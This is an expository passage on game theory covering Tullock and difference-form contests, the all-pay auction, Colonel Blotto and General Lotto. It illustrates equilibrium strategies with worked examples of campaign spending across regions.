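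Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found that a broad class of contests has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. Their main condition concerns the elasticity of a player's chance of winning, which is the percentage by which that chance rises when the player spends one per cent more. In a two-player Tullock contest, this elasticity is R times the player's chance of losing. When both players spend the same amount, it is therefore R/2, which reaches 1 when R reaches 2.

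They described their result as partial support for the all-pay auction's robustness, and it did not rule out other equilibria with different payoffs. Ewerhart's *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (2017) gave conditions under which every equilibrium of a slightly noisy contest has the same payoffs and total spending as the all-pay auction. His *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) then proved that the two-player Tullock contest has only one mixed-strategy equilibrium.

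When R is at least 2, a two-player Tullock contest has the same payoffs and average spending as the all-pay auction. This is surprising because a contest with R = 2 is not very decisive. A firm that outspends its rival by a third still loses 36 per cent of the time.

Other forms of luck can break the match with the all-pay auction. In Amegashie's model, one of two officials awards the licence, and the firms don't know which. One always picks the bigger spender, and the other follows the lottery rule. If the stakes are equal, even a tiny chance of facing the official who picks the bigger spender rules out a pure equilibrium, since a firm could always gain by outspending its rival by a cent. With stakes of 10 and 6 million, a pure equilibrium still exists if that chance is at most 3 per cent. When the chance is in an intermediate range, the contest has several equilibria with different payoffs,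 only some of which match the all-pay auction.

### When the gap counts instead of the ratio

In a Tullock contest, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of spending. Spending 2 million against 1 million gives the same chance as 20 against 10, and one euro against nothing wins for certain. The economist Jack Hirshleifer objected in 1989 that battles don't work this way, and proposed that the chance of winning should depend on the difference between the two sides' forces. He thought each extra unit should raise an army's chance by more than the last while the army is outnumbered, and by less once it is ahead. Ewerhart (2021) proves in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that no smooth rule that treats both sides alike and depends only on the ratio has this property.

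*Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) solves the simplest version. A firm that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability 1/2 + s(x − y), up to the point where it wins or loses for certain. Suppose the licence is worth 10 million euros to each firm, and x and y are in millions. If s is below 0.1, spending an extra million raises a firm's expected winnings by less than a million, so neither firm spends anything and each has an even chance of winning. A Tullock contest cannot end this way unless R is zero, because a firm whose rival spent nothing could win the licence for certain by spending a single euro.

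If s = 0.15, a lead of 3.33 million guarantees a win. In one equilibrium, each firm spends nothing a third of the time and 5 million otherwise. A firm that spends nothing can win only if its rival also spends nothing, and then wins half the time, so its expected profit is 10 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1.67 million. A firm that spends 5 million always beats a rival that spends nothing and beats a rival that spends 5 million half the time, so its expected profit is 6.67 − 5 = 1.67 million. For any s between 0.1 and 0.2, total spending averages 1/s million. It therefore jumps from nothing to nearly 10 million as s passes 0.1, then falls to 5 million at s = 0.2.

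As s grows further, the equilibrium converges to that of the all-pay auction, but it never matches the auction as early as the Tullock contest does. At s = 0.2 a lead of 2.5 million guarantees a win, yet the firms keep half of the prize. In a Tullock contest with R = 2, the firms keep none of it, even though a firm that spends 5 million against 2.5 million wins only 80 per cent of the time. When only the gap in spending counts, both firms can spend nothing and each have an even chance of winning. They can't both stay out of a Tullock contest, because a tiny sum spent against nothing would win for certain.

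Smoother noise leads to similar results. In *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun (2018) prove that Hirshleifer's version has exactly one equilibrium if the stakes are equal, and that it uses finitely many amounts, including zero. Ewerhart's later typology for unequal stakes has four kinds of equilibrium, called peace, submission, insurgency and war. In peace neither side spends anything, and in submission only the stronger side does. In an insurgency the stronger side always spends the same amount, while the weaker side randomises between staying out and attacking. In war both sides randomise. As the noise vanishes, the stronger side's payoff approaches v1 − v2 and the weaker side's approaches zero. In *Success in contests*, Levine and Mattozzi (2022) show that with normally distributed noise, the distribution over finitely many amounts approaches the uniform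 distribution of the all-pay auction as the noise vanishes.

The typology depends on the kind of noise. With Che and Gale's straight-line rule, insurgency occurs only if the weaker side's stake is exactly 1/s, so it would almost never be seen. With normal or logistic noise, it occurs over a range of stakes.

*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) gives another reason to doubt any particular list of amounts. It sets a player's chance of winning at 1/2 + (*x* − *y*)(*c* − *b*(*x* + *y*) + *axy*), where *x* is that player's effort and *y* is the opponent's. If *a* is positive, extra spending by the side that is ahead makes the other side's extra spending less effective, as it always does in a Tullock contest. If the prize is worth 1, a unit of effort costs 0.5, and *b* and *c* both equal 1, each player's effort rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as *a* rises from 0 to 2. Above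 2, the players have to randomise, and average effort falls to 0.4 at *a* = 2.5.

Equilibrium there fixes only the mean and variance of each player's effort. One equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.6. Other distributions with the same mean and variance work equally well, as long as the formula still gives chances between 0 and 1. Under Tullock's formula, players in equilibrium choose from an infinite list of amounts, each with an exact probability, and under Che and Gale's they choose from a short list. An observer who doesn't know which formula a ministry uses has more reason to trust predictions about average spending and payoffs than about which amounts firms will choose.

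## Colonel Blotto with equal budgets

The last few sections dealt with contests for a single prize. Suppose instead that two candidates each have 9 million euros left for the last week of a campaign and must divide it among several regions.

In the Colonel Blotto game with equal budgets, two players each divide a budget X over n battlefields at the same time. Unspent budget has no value. An allocation is a list of nonnegative amounts x₁, …, xₙ that add up to at most X. Battlefield j is worth vⱼ to both players. The player who allocates more to a battlefield wins it, and the players split its value if they allocate equal amounts. Each player's payoff is the total value they win.

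The two players' payoffs always add up to V, the total value of the battlefields. Since the players have the same budget and options, each must expect V/2 in equilibrium. A strategy that averages at least V/2 against every allocation is therefore an equilibrium strategy, and solving the game means finding one.

With two battlefields of equal value, every split of the full budget is equally good. If one battlefield is worth more, a player can secure at least half of the total value by sending everything there, because the rival can at best match this and tie both battlefields.

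With three equal battlefields, a rival who knows a player's fixed allocation can always win two of them. The player therefore has to randomise to secure half the value.

### Marginals and coupling

A mixed strategy in this game is a probability distribution over whole allocations. A candidate's expected payoff is the sum, over all regions, of the region's value times the chance of winning it. That chance depends only on each candidate's marginal distribution in the region, which is the distribution of their spending there taken alone. The expected payoff therefore doesn't depend on how a candidate's spending in one region is related to their spending in another.

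For example, suppose one candidate picks one of the six orderings of 1, 3 and 5 million at random, while another picks at random from only (1, 3, 5), (3, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 3). In every region, each spends 1, 3 or 5 million with equal probability, so they do equally well on average against any rival. A third candidate who drew the three amounts independently would also do equally well, but would exceed the budget 10 times in 27.

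A coupling is a joint distribution over all battlefields with given marginal distributions, and the budget limits which couplings are possible. Solving the game therefore means finding marginals that secure half the value, then finding a coupling of them whose total spending never exceeds the budget. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game Using Multi-marginal Couplings* connects the second step with the statistical theory of joint mixability, which covers when random amounts can be coupled so that their sum is constant. The sum must be constant here because each player's average spending has to equal its budget, and a total that never exceeds its own average must always equal it.

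### Why uniform marginals secure half

Laslier and Picard (2000), in *Distributive politics*, study two parties that each promise shares of a fixed sum X to n voters, who vote for the party that offers them more. This is the Colonel Blotto game with voters as battlefields of equal value. They prove that a strategy is optimal if the amount it sends to each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2X/n. With 9 million euros and three battlefields, that range is 0 to 6 million euros.

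Suppose a player's spending on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2X/n. A rival who spends y on a battlefield wins it with probability n·y/(2X) if y is at most 2X/n, and with certainty if y is larger. Ties have probability zero. In either case the probability is at most n·y/(2X). The rival's amounts add up to at most X, so it wins at most n/(2X) · X = n/2 battlefields on average, which is half of them.

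Against an equilibrium strategy, a rival who spends more than 2X/n on some battlefield wastes the excess. Any other way of spending the whole budget, including an even split, wins exactly half of the battlefields on average. However, a candidate who always split the budget evenly would be easy to beat.

The uniform distribution also appeared in the contest for one licence between firms with equal stakes, for a related reason. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) studies a version in which spending must stay within the budget only on average. Money spent on one battlefield is unavailable for the others, so it has an implicit price, and at that price each battlefield is an all-pay auction.

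Coupling the amounts is easy if the number of battlefields is even. A player can pair them up, set aside 2X/n for each pair, and send a random part of that sum to one battlefield and the rest to the other. If the number is odd, the player can pair all but three battlefields, so the hard part is coupling the amounts for those three.

### The disk solution

Borel gave two solutions for three equal battlefields in his lectures at the University of Paris in 1936–37, which Ville edited for publication in 1938. The better-known of the two, now called the disk solution, works as follows with a budget of 9 million:

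- Draw an equilateral triangle with a height of 9 and let each side stand for a region. The distances from any point inside the triangle to its three sides add up to 9, so every point is a way of dividing the budget.
- Draw the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Its radius is 3. Place a hemisphere on it, like a dome.
- Choose a random point on the dome, with equal areas equally likely, and drop it straight down to the floor.
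- Spend in each region the distance from the landing point to that region's side.

If the point lands in the centre, the candidate spends 3 million in each region. If it lands where the circle touches a side, the candidate spends nothing in that side's region and 4.5 million in each of the others. If it lands directly opposite on the circle, the candidate spends 6 million in that region and 1.5 million in each of the others.

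The spending is uniform because equally thick slices of a sphere have equal surface areas, as Archimedes showed. The slices near the ends are smaller around, but their surface is more tilted, and the two effects cancel out. The chosen point on the dome and its landing point are the same distance from a vertical wall standing on one side of the triangle. If the dome is cut into six slices parallel to this wall, each 1 unit thick, the point has a probability of 1/6 of being in each slice. Thinner slices of equal thickness are also equally likely, so the distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6.

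Choosing points evenly from the circle itself would not work because it would produce too many middling amounts. The dome is steep at its edge, so half of the points chosen from it land in the outermost quarter of the circle's area, and the candidate rarely splits the money evenly.

### Other ways to couple the same marginals

The allocations that give no region more than 6 million fill a regular hexagon inside the triangle. Borel's second solution covers the whole hexagon, with a probability density that is zero at the centre and rises linearly to the edge, where it is the same at every point.

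Gross and Wagner shrank the set of allocations by replacing the hexagon with six smaller ones, each a third as wide. With a budget of 9 million, these are centred on the six orderings of 1, 3 and 5 million. The candidate rolls a die to choose an ordering, then adjusts each amount by up to 1 million using a smaller version of the hexagon solution. Each region is equally likely to get 0 to 2, 2 to 4 or 4 to 6 million, and every amount within each range is equally likely. Replacing each small hexagon with six still smaller ones cuts the total area by a third, and repeating this step can bring the area as close to zero as one likes.

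Weinstein, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, described an equilibrium whose allocations form a one-dimensional set, and extended it to more battlefields. Two line segments are in fact enough for three regions. The candidate tosses a coin and picks a random point on one of these segments, with every point equally likely:

- heads: from (0, 6, 3) to (3, 0, 6)
- tails: from (3, 6, 0) to (6, 0, 3)

After heads, the first region gets between 0 and 3 million and the third gets between 3 and 6 million. After tails, these ranges are swapped. The second region gets between 0 and 6 million either way. Across both outcomes, each region's amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6 million, and the three amounts always add up to 9 million. Bichler and Ghosh use mixtures of segments like these in a fast algorithm that draws allocations from an exact equilibrium.

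These solutions produce similar allocations. The largest, middle and smallest amounts average 4.95, 3 and 1.05 million in the disk solution, and exactly 5, 3 and 1 million in the two-segment solution. The choice between them would matter if a rival found out what the candidate was spending in the first region. The rival could then work out the whole two-segment allocation and win two seats, but with the disk solution would know only the sum of the other two amounts and the range in which each must lie.

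### What all equilibria have in common

Gross and Wagner believed that every equilibrium with three equal battlefields has uniform marginals, but they could not prove it. In 2000 Laslier and Picard still called the general claim a conjecture, but they proved that no equilibrium strategy sends more than 2X/n to a battlefield. An equilibrium strategy wins at least half on average against any rival, while a player who sometimes sent more than 2X/n would win less than half on average against the disk solution, because the excess is wasted. Bichler and Ghosh credit the proof of uniform marginals for three equal battlefields to Roberson's 2006 paper.

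The hexagon solution shows why the marginals must be uniform in this case. It spreads its probability over every allocation that gives no region more than 6 million. Because the game is constant-sum, these allocations must all win exactly half in expectation against any equilibrium strategy, except perhaps for a set with probability zero. Moving a million from one region to another therefore leaves the candidate's expected winnings unchanged, so an extra million adds the same chance of winning in every region, however much the candidate already spends there. This is true only if the rival's spending in each region is uniformly distributed.

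The equilibrium thus determines the distribution of a player's spending in each region but not how spending is coupled across regions. An analyst who observes many campaigns could check whether spending in each region is uniformly distributed. The theory does not predict which regions get large amounts together, apart from what the budget implies.

### More than three equal battlefields

Gross and Wagner extended the disk solution to any number of equal battlefields by replacing the triangle with a regular polygon that has one side for each battlefield. The distances from any point inside a regular polygon to its sides add up to the same total, and the argument about slices of the dome works for any side. The only other change is the radius, which becomes X/n.

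Laslier and Picard point out that for n above 3 this solution no longer treats all battlefields alike. Battlefields on adjacent sides get similar amounts. With twelve battlefields, the correlation between neighbours is 0.87, so the player is strong on one half of the polygon and weak on the other. If n is even, the amounts for opposite sides always add up to 2X/n. Any two amounts, except those for opposite sides, determine all the others, however many battlefields there are. There are (n − 1)!/2 ways to arrange the battlefields around the polygon, which makes 12 different disk solutions for five battlefields. A player can also mix them.

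In the electoral version, these results limit how unequal the parties' promises can be. No voter is offered more than twice the average share. With many voters, the disk solution gives the poorest half about a quarter of the money on average and the richest fifth about 35 per cent. The exact figures depend on the coupling, but the average variance of the shares is the same for every coupling of uniform marginals.

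### Battlefields of unequal value

If the battlefields have different values, the range of each uniform distribution must be proportional to the battlefield's value. Suppose the amount a player sends to battlefield j is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2X·vⱼ/V. A rival who spends y there wins it with probability at most y·V/(2X·vⱼ), so its expected winnings on that battlefield are at most y·V/(2X). This bound per unit spent is the same on every battlefield because vⱼ cancels. Since the rival's total budget is X, its expected winnings over all battlefields are again at most V/2.

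The top of the range can't exceed the player's budget, so the uniform strategy works only if no battlefield is worth more than half the total. If one is, both players spend everything on it. Suppose that three regions have 7, 3 and 2 seats. A candidate who spends the whole budget in the first region wins at least half of the 12 seats on average, because a rival who does the same ties everywhere and one who spends less there wins at most 5 seats. With 6, 3 and 3 seats, spending everything in the first region and the uniform strategy are both optimal.

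When no battlefield is worth more than half the total value, a suitable coupling always exists. Gross showed how to construct one in *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, a second RAND memorandum from 1950, and Laslier used the same method half a century later. As Kovenock and Roberson describe it, the player sorts the battlefields into three groups and draws a triangle whose side lengths equal the groups' total values. The player then chooses a point with the dome as before and divides each group's money in proportion to the values of its battlefields.

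Suppose five regions have 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 seats, and each candidate has 12 million euros. The groups {5}, {3, 1} and {2, 1} give a triangle with sides 5, 4 and 3. The largest circle that fits inside it has radius 1, so the distance h from the chosen point to each side is uniform between 0 and 2.

| Region's seats | Length of its group's side | Spending (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
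| 5 | 5 | 5·h₁ | 0 to 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 3·h₂ | 0 to 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1·h₂ | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2·h₃ | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1·h₃ | 0 to 2 |

The total is 5h₁ + 4h₂ + 3h₃, which is twice the area of the triangle, so it is always 12. The candidate sometimes spends almost nothing in the largest region. If the point lands where the circle touches the longest side, the five amounts are 0, 5.4, 1.8, 3.2 and 1.6 million.

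Grouping fails for four equal battlefields, since any three groups have values of 2, 1 and 1, which form a flat triangle. Pairing the battlefields works instead. Grouping also forces spending on battlefields in the same group to rise and fall together. Kovenock and Roberson mention an alternative by Thomas, who gives each battlefield its own side of an irregular polygon. The polygon must have a circle that touches every side, which is impossible for some sets of values. For example, no four-sided polygon with sides 1, 1, 1 and 2 has such a circle, because the two pairs of opposite sides would need equal total lengths.

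In *How two-party competition treats minorities*, Laslier (2002) applies the case of unequal battlefield values to parties that compete for the votes of groups of different sizes. If no group is a majority, the parties treat all voters alike in equilibrium, whatever the size of their group. The offer to each voter is equally likely to be any amount between nothing and twice the average. If one group has more than half of the voters, both parties offer it everything.

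These results all assume that the players agree on what each battlefield is worth. If they don't, the game is no longer constant-sum, and both players may win more than half of the total value by their own valuations. Kovenock and Roberson found that such games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and not only for a few specially chosen sets of values.

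## General Lotto: budgets that bind only on average

In the Colonel Blotto game, finding good marginal distributions is usually easier than coupling them so that no allocation exceeds the budget. The General Lotto game removes the coupling problem. It has the same rules as Colonel Blotto, except that a player's total allocation has to stay within the budget only on average. A candidate with 9 million euros may follow a plan of sometimes spending 15 million, as long as the plan's average total is at most 9 million.

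This changes the game even when there is only one region. Suppose candidate A has 12 million and candidate B has 9 million. With hard budgets, A wins for certain. With average budgets, if A always spends 12 million, B can win nearly three quarters of the time by spending slightly more than 12 million that often and nothing otherwise. A therefore has to randomise too.

### Where the game comes from

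*Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 1980, reprinted 2011) studies two investors who each start with one unit of capital and care only about finishing with more money than the other. Each may first swap the capital for any gamble that pays one unit on average. An investor who keeps 100 euros is easy to beat, because the rival can swap their own 100 for a 99 per cent chance of 101. The best strategy is to multiply the capital by a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2, then buy the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of its return. The same portfolio gives the fastest long-run growth to someone who invests repeatedly. A sequel, *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988), treats other objectives that depend on the ratio of the two fortunes, such as the expected ratio itself.

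Roger Myerson used the same constraint for elections in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities under Alternative Electoral Systems* (1993). Each candidate chooses a distribution with a mean of 1 and draws a separate offer from it for every voter. Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games* (2008) gave General Lotto its name and solved a version with whole units as a step towards Colonel Blotto. Hart also used an intermediate game, Colonel Lotto, in which players in effect shuffle the battlefields at random before sending out their forces, so only the sizes of the forces matter (*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*). General Lotto lets those sizes follow any distribution with the right average.

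Kovenock and Roberson distinguish two readings of an average budget. With a single battlefield, a player's random allocation must balance the budget on average. With a continuum of identical battlefields, the distribution describes how a player divides its forces among them. The second reading suits a candidate who makes promises to a million voters, because the candidate can draw each promise separately from the distribution and the total will almost certainly be very close to the budget.

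The first reading suits a policy set in advance and applied many times. For example, a police force might choose the probabilities of sending out small and large patrols each night, subject to an average for the year. This works only if unused resources carry over from one night to the next. The reading does not suit a general who fights a single battle, because there are no other battles to average over.

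### Finding the equilibrium from the price of money

Suppose the two candidates, with 12 and 9 million, compete for five regions with 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 seats, and each wants to win as many seats as possible on average. Because the budget limits only average total spending, a candidate can move average spending freely from one region to another. In equilibrium, an extra million must therefore be worth the same number of seats wherever the candidate spends it. Economists call this number, λ, the shadow price of the budget. In every region, the candidate behaves as if spending a million meant giving up λ seats.

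This makes each region an all-pay auction. If A's shadow price is λ_A and B's is λ_B, a region with v seats is worth v/λ_A million to A and v/λ_B million to B. A has more money, so its shadow price must be lower and its stakes higher. If A's price were higher, A would be the weaker bidder in every region and would spend less than B. As in the contest with stakes of 10 and 6 million, A draws its spending in each region uniformly between zero and B's stake. B spends nothing with some probability and otherwise draws from the same range.

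It remains to find the prices at which both candidates spend exactly their budgets:

- A spends half of B's stake on average, which is v/(2λ_B) million in a region with v seats. Over all 12 seats this comes to 6/λ_B million, and it must equal 12, so λ_B = 0.5.
- B spends its own stake squared, divided by twice A's stake, which is v·λ_A/(2λ_B²) million. With λ_B = 0.5, this comes to 24·λ_A million over all 12 seats. It must equal 9, so λ_A = 0.375.

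In the largest region the stakes are therefore 13.3 million for A and 10 million for B. A is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 10 million. B skips the region a quarter of the time and otherwise chooses its spending the same way. In the other regions, the maximum spending is 6, 4, 2 and 2 million. B wins half the time when it competes, so it wins each region with probability 0.375. On average B wins 4.5 seats and A wins 7.5.

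For the general solution, let A's budget be 1 and B's be b ≤ 1, and let the battlefield values vᵢ sum to 1. The shadow prices are b/2 for A and 1/2 for B.

| | A (budget 1) | B (budget b) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending nothing to battlefield i | 0 | 1 − b |
| Otherwise | evenly spread from 0 to 2vᵢ | evenly spread from 0 to 2vᵢ |
| Average sent to battlefield i | vᵢ | b·vᵢ |
| Expected payoff | 1 − b/2 | b/2 |

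No deviation is profitable. A's distributions are the same as with equal budgets, so B again earns at most y/2 by sending y to a battlefield, and at most b/2 on average across all battlefields.

If A sends x to battlefield i, it beats B with probability at most (1 − b) + b·x/(2vᵢ), so its expected gain there is at most (1 − b)vᵢ + b·x/2. Summed over the battlefields, this gives A at most (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2 when it sends an average total of 1. Any positive amount wins a battlefield with probability at least 1 − b, because B sends nothing there that often, but A must send more to raise its chances further. Both players reach these limits with the strategies in the table, because neither ever sends more than 2vᵢ to battlefield i.

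Kovenock and Roberson prove that these marginals are the only ones possible in equilibrium when the players agree on the values. How a player correlates its allocations across battlefields makes no difference, so A and B can draw each battlefield's amount independently.

The payoffs depend only on the ratio of the budgets. B wins 4.5 of the 12 seats on average whether they are divided into five regions or fifty, equal or unequal. If A's budget doubles to 24 million, B's average falls to 2.25 seats. Whenever B's budget is smaller than A's, its average share of the seats is smaller than its share of the money. With the original budgets of 12 and 9 million, B has 43 per cent of the money and wins 37.5 per cent of the seats on average.

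### From Lotto back to the all-pay auction

Lotto games can also be used to solve all-pay auctions. Hart's *Allocation Games with Caps* reduces these auctions to expenditure games, in which each player chooses only how much to spend on average. The solution of the Lotto game then gives the chances of winning.

In the contest for one licence worth 10 million to firm A and 6 million to firm B, let a and c be the average spending of A and B in millions, with c no larger than a. B wins with probability c/(2a), so its payoff is 6·c/(2a) − c, or c·(3/a − 1). If a were below 3, B would want to spend more, and if a were above 3, B would want to spend nothing, so a must be 3. A's payoff is 10·(1 − c/(2a)) − a, which is largest when 5c = a², so c is 1.8. These are the same averages we found earlier from the full distributions.

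### When the players value battlefields differently

The same method works if the players value the battlefields differently, but A may have the higher stake on some battlefields and B on others. A's stake is higher wherever the ratio of its value to B's is greater than λ_A/λ_B. The same kind of bound rules out profitable deviations, so any pair of prices at which both players spend exactly their budgets gives an equilibrium. There is only one such pair when values are common, but there can be several when they differ, because the prices affect which battlefields each player fights hard for, and that in turn affects the prices.

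Kovenock and Roberson give an example with five equilibria. Two candidates, A and B, have 10 million each and compete over 20 regions, whose values add up to 100 points for each candidate. Nine regions are worth 9 points each to A and 1 to B, another nine are worth 1 to A and 9 to B, and the last two are worth 5 to both. The table shows three of the equilibria. In the other two, the candidates swap roles.

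| | Even | A ahead | A far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff (points) | 82 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| B's payoff (points) | 82 | 76.2 | 53.8 |
| A's spending on its own nine regions (millions) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| A's spending on the two shared regions | 5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| A's spending on B's nine regions | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| B's spending on its own nine regions | 4.5 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| B's spending on the two shared regions | 5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
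| B's spending on A's nine regions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

In the last column, A spends two thirds of its money in regions it hardly cares about. These regions are worth 81 points to B, so B has to spend nearly its whole budget defending them. A can therefore hold its own regions and the two shared ones very cheaply, which leaves it plenty to spend in B's. An extra million is worth 2.9 points to B but less than half a point to A, so A has no better use for the money. Each candidate's plan is a best reply to the other's, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

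The theory doesn't predict which of the five equilibria the candidates will play, and they have opposite preferences among them. But they have a common interest in avoiding the lopsided ones, where their payoffs add up to 146 points instead of 164. They would do better still by agreeing not to compete in each other's favourite regions. Each would then win 81 points from its own regions and an average of 5 from the shared ones.

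The example still has several equilibria after slight changes to all the values and both budgets, so the multiplicity doesn't depend on its regular numbers. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* gives an upper bound of 3n + 3 on the number of solutions for n battlefields. The two budget conditions reduce to one equation in the ratio of the shadow prices. This equation changes form only where the ratio equals the ratio of the players' values for some battlefield, so it has at most n + 1 forms, each a cubic with at most three solutions.

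### The objection that real budgets bind every time

Most real budgets limit a player's actual spending, so a limit on average spending may be a poor substitute. If A draws its spending independently in the five regions, its total exceeds 12 million half the time, and a typical total misses the budget by 3 or 4 million. The problem shrinks as the number of regions grows. With n equally valuable regions, the standard deviation of A's total is about 58/√n per cent of the budget, which is 26 per cent with five regions, 6 per cent with a hundred and 0.06 per cent with a million voters, each treated as a region.

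A player can also obey a hard budget by rescaling its draws. Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, have each player draw an amount for every battlefield independently and then scale all the amounts so that they add up to the budget. If A has a budget of 12 million and its draws total 15 million, it multiplies each by 12/15. They prove that these strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the Colonel Blotto game, and that the most a player could gain by deviating becomes negligible relative to the total value as the number of battlefields grows. The proof allows the players to disagree about the battlefields' values, but it requires those values to meet certain conditions.

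A budget that binds only on average favours the weaker player, who can skip many battlefields and spend more on the rest than a hard budget may allow. Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation of Colonel Blotto from about ten battlefields. When battlefields are equally valuable, the payoffs in the two games always differ by less than the value of one battlefield. They are the same when b is at least 2/n, as Kovenock and Roberson note. When b is smaller, B's Lotto payoff of b/2 is less than 1/n, and a hard budget cannot increase it.

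Using General Lotto to approximate a contest with hard budgets causes a small error in A's payoff but can cause a large one in B's. Suppose there are ten equal regions, and candidates A and B have 12 million and 1 million. In General Lotto, B wins 0.42 regions on average. With hard budgets, A can send 1.2 million to every region, which is more than B's whole budget, so B wins nothing. A weak player who relied on the Lotto payoff could therefore decide to fight when it has no chance of winning a region.

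Unequal regions can cause larger errors. Suppose one region has ten of the 12 seats, A has 12 million and B has 9 million. A can send slightly more than 9 million to that region and limit B to two seats, while B would win 4.5 seats on average in General Lotto. Adding more small regions would not help as long as one region held most of the seats.

The main argument for the model is that theorists can solve it in cases where Colonel Blotto is too hard. Paarporn and Marden quote Myerson's remark that the simplified formulation would yield results about "more complicated situations". In his paper, Myerson compared voting rules in elections with several candidates and found that the rules that can guarantee seats to minorities lead to the most unequal campaign promises.

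The Lotto version also has an exact formula for the payoffs when one side already has forces in place on some battlefields. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (2026) relaxes the assumption that players can randomise in any way, and studies a General Lotto game in which one player can use only a restricted set of allocation strategies.

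## Colonel Blotto with unequal budgets

Suppose again that two candidates compete for regions of equal value and that neither can ever exceed its budget, but that A now has more money than B. Let ρ be B's budget divided by A's. If A's budget is 1, ρ is the b of the General Lotto game. Brian Roberson solved this game in 2006 for three or more battlefields. B's average share of the n battlefields depends on ρ as follows:

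| Ratio of budgets | B's share |
|---|---|
| ρ above 2/n | ρ/2 |
| ρ from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²ρ) |
| ρ between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) | 2k/(n²(k + 1)) |
| ρ at or below 1/n | 0 |

Here k is B's budget divided by what A has left after sending an amount equal to B's entire budget to each of n − 1 battlefields, rounded down. In the last row, A can match or exceed B's entire budget on every battlefield. If ρ is exactly 1/n, the result in that row also requires that A win ties.

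With ten regions and 20 million euros for A, the formulas give:

| B's budget (millions) | ρ | B's share | B's share in General Lotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.06 |
| 2.1 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

### Why the weaker side abandons regions at random

If B has 10 million, both candidates can use their General Lotto distributions without exceeding their budgets. A sends each region an amount between 0 and 4 million, with every amount equally likely. B skips each region half the time and otherwise chooses an amount the same way. B can do this by picking five regions at random and dividing its money among them as it would in a game with equal budgets.

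If B instead competed in every region, sending each between 0 and 2 million, A could win them all by sending 2 million to each. Against B's equilibrium strategy, the same allocation wins only three quarters of the regions. B has to choose which regions to skip at random, because if A knew which five they were, it could send 4 million to each of the others and again win everything.

Against A's equilibrium strategy, each million that B spends wins a quarter of a region on average, however B divides the money, as long as no region gets more than 4 million. Abandoning regions therefore wins B nothing extra. B does it because any other plan would give A a better reply. A never leaves a region empty, since even a few euros win it half the time.

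Kovenock and Roberson call B's strategy "guerrilla warfare" and A's "stochastic complete coverage". They contrast this game with a version Lawrence Friedman solved in 1958, in which the lottery rule decides each region. There, both candidates fund every region in proportion to its value. B would send 1 million to each region and win a third of them on average, instead of a quarter.

Much of Roberson's proof concerns the coupling. If B had 9 million, it would compete in 4.5 regions on average. It couldn't alternate between four and five regions and always average 2 million in each, because four regions would cost 8 million and five would cost 10 million. Its average spending per region has to depend on how many regions it enters, yet the amounts must still be evenly spread overall. Roberson showed that such a coupling always exists when ρ is above 2/n, and that the distributions for each region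 are the only ones possible in equilibrium.

### When the budget stops B from concentrating

With 3 million, B would enter only 1.5 regions on average in General Lotto and would sometimes send as much as 4 million to one of them. Under a hard budget, B can send at most 3 million to a region, so A has no reason to send more than that either.

In equilibrium, B picks two regions at random and splits its 3 million between them at a random point. Each of the two is equally likely to get any amount from 0 to 3 million. The average is 1.5 million per region, so B can afford exactly two. By the same argument, B enters two regions on average for every ρ from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n, whereas in General Lotto it would enter fewer as its budget shrank.

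Concentrating further would make B predictable. If B always sent its 3 million to a single region, A could outbid it in six of the ten regions and limit B to an average of 0.4 regions, compared with the 0.67 that B secures by splitting the money at random.

One equilibrium strategy for A is to send each region exactly 3 million with probability 1/3 and, with probability 2/3, an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 3 million. This averages 2 million per region, which uses up A's 20 million. If B sends x million to a region, it wins that region with probability 2x/9, so B wins two thirds of a region on average with 3 million, however it divides the money. This assumes that A wins ties at 3 million. If it doesn't, A can send 3 million plus a cent instead.

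Roberson (2010) corrected the theorem for this range in *Errata*. Only the weaker side's distribution is unique, because the stronger side's no longer has to be continuous. In the example, A could send each region 1, 2 or 3 million with equal probability. To do this, A could give 3 million to three regions, 2 million to four and 1 million to three two thirds of the time, and give 3 million to four regions, 2 million to two and 1 million to four the rest of the time. B can outbid a 1 million allocation in two regions, or both the 1 and the 2 million allocations in one region. Either way, B wins two thirds of a region on average, as before. The payoffs are still unique because the game is constant-sum.

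Extra money gains B more in this range than in General Lotto. Raising B's budget from 3 to 4 million wins B another third of a region on average, compared with a quarter in General Lotto.

### Just enough to cover all regions but one

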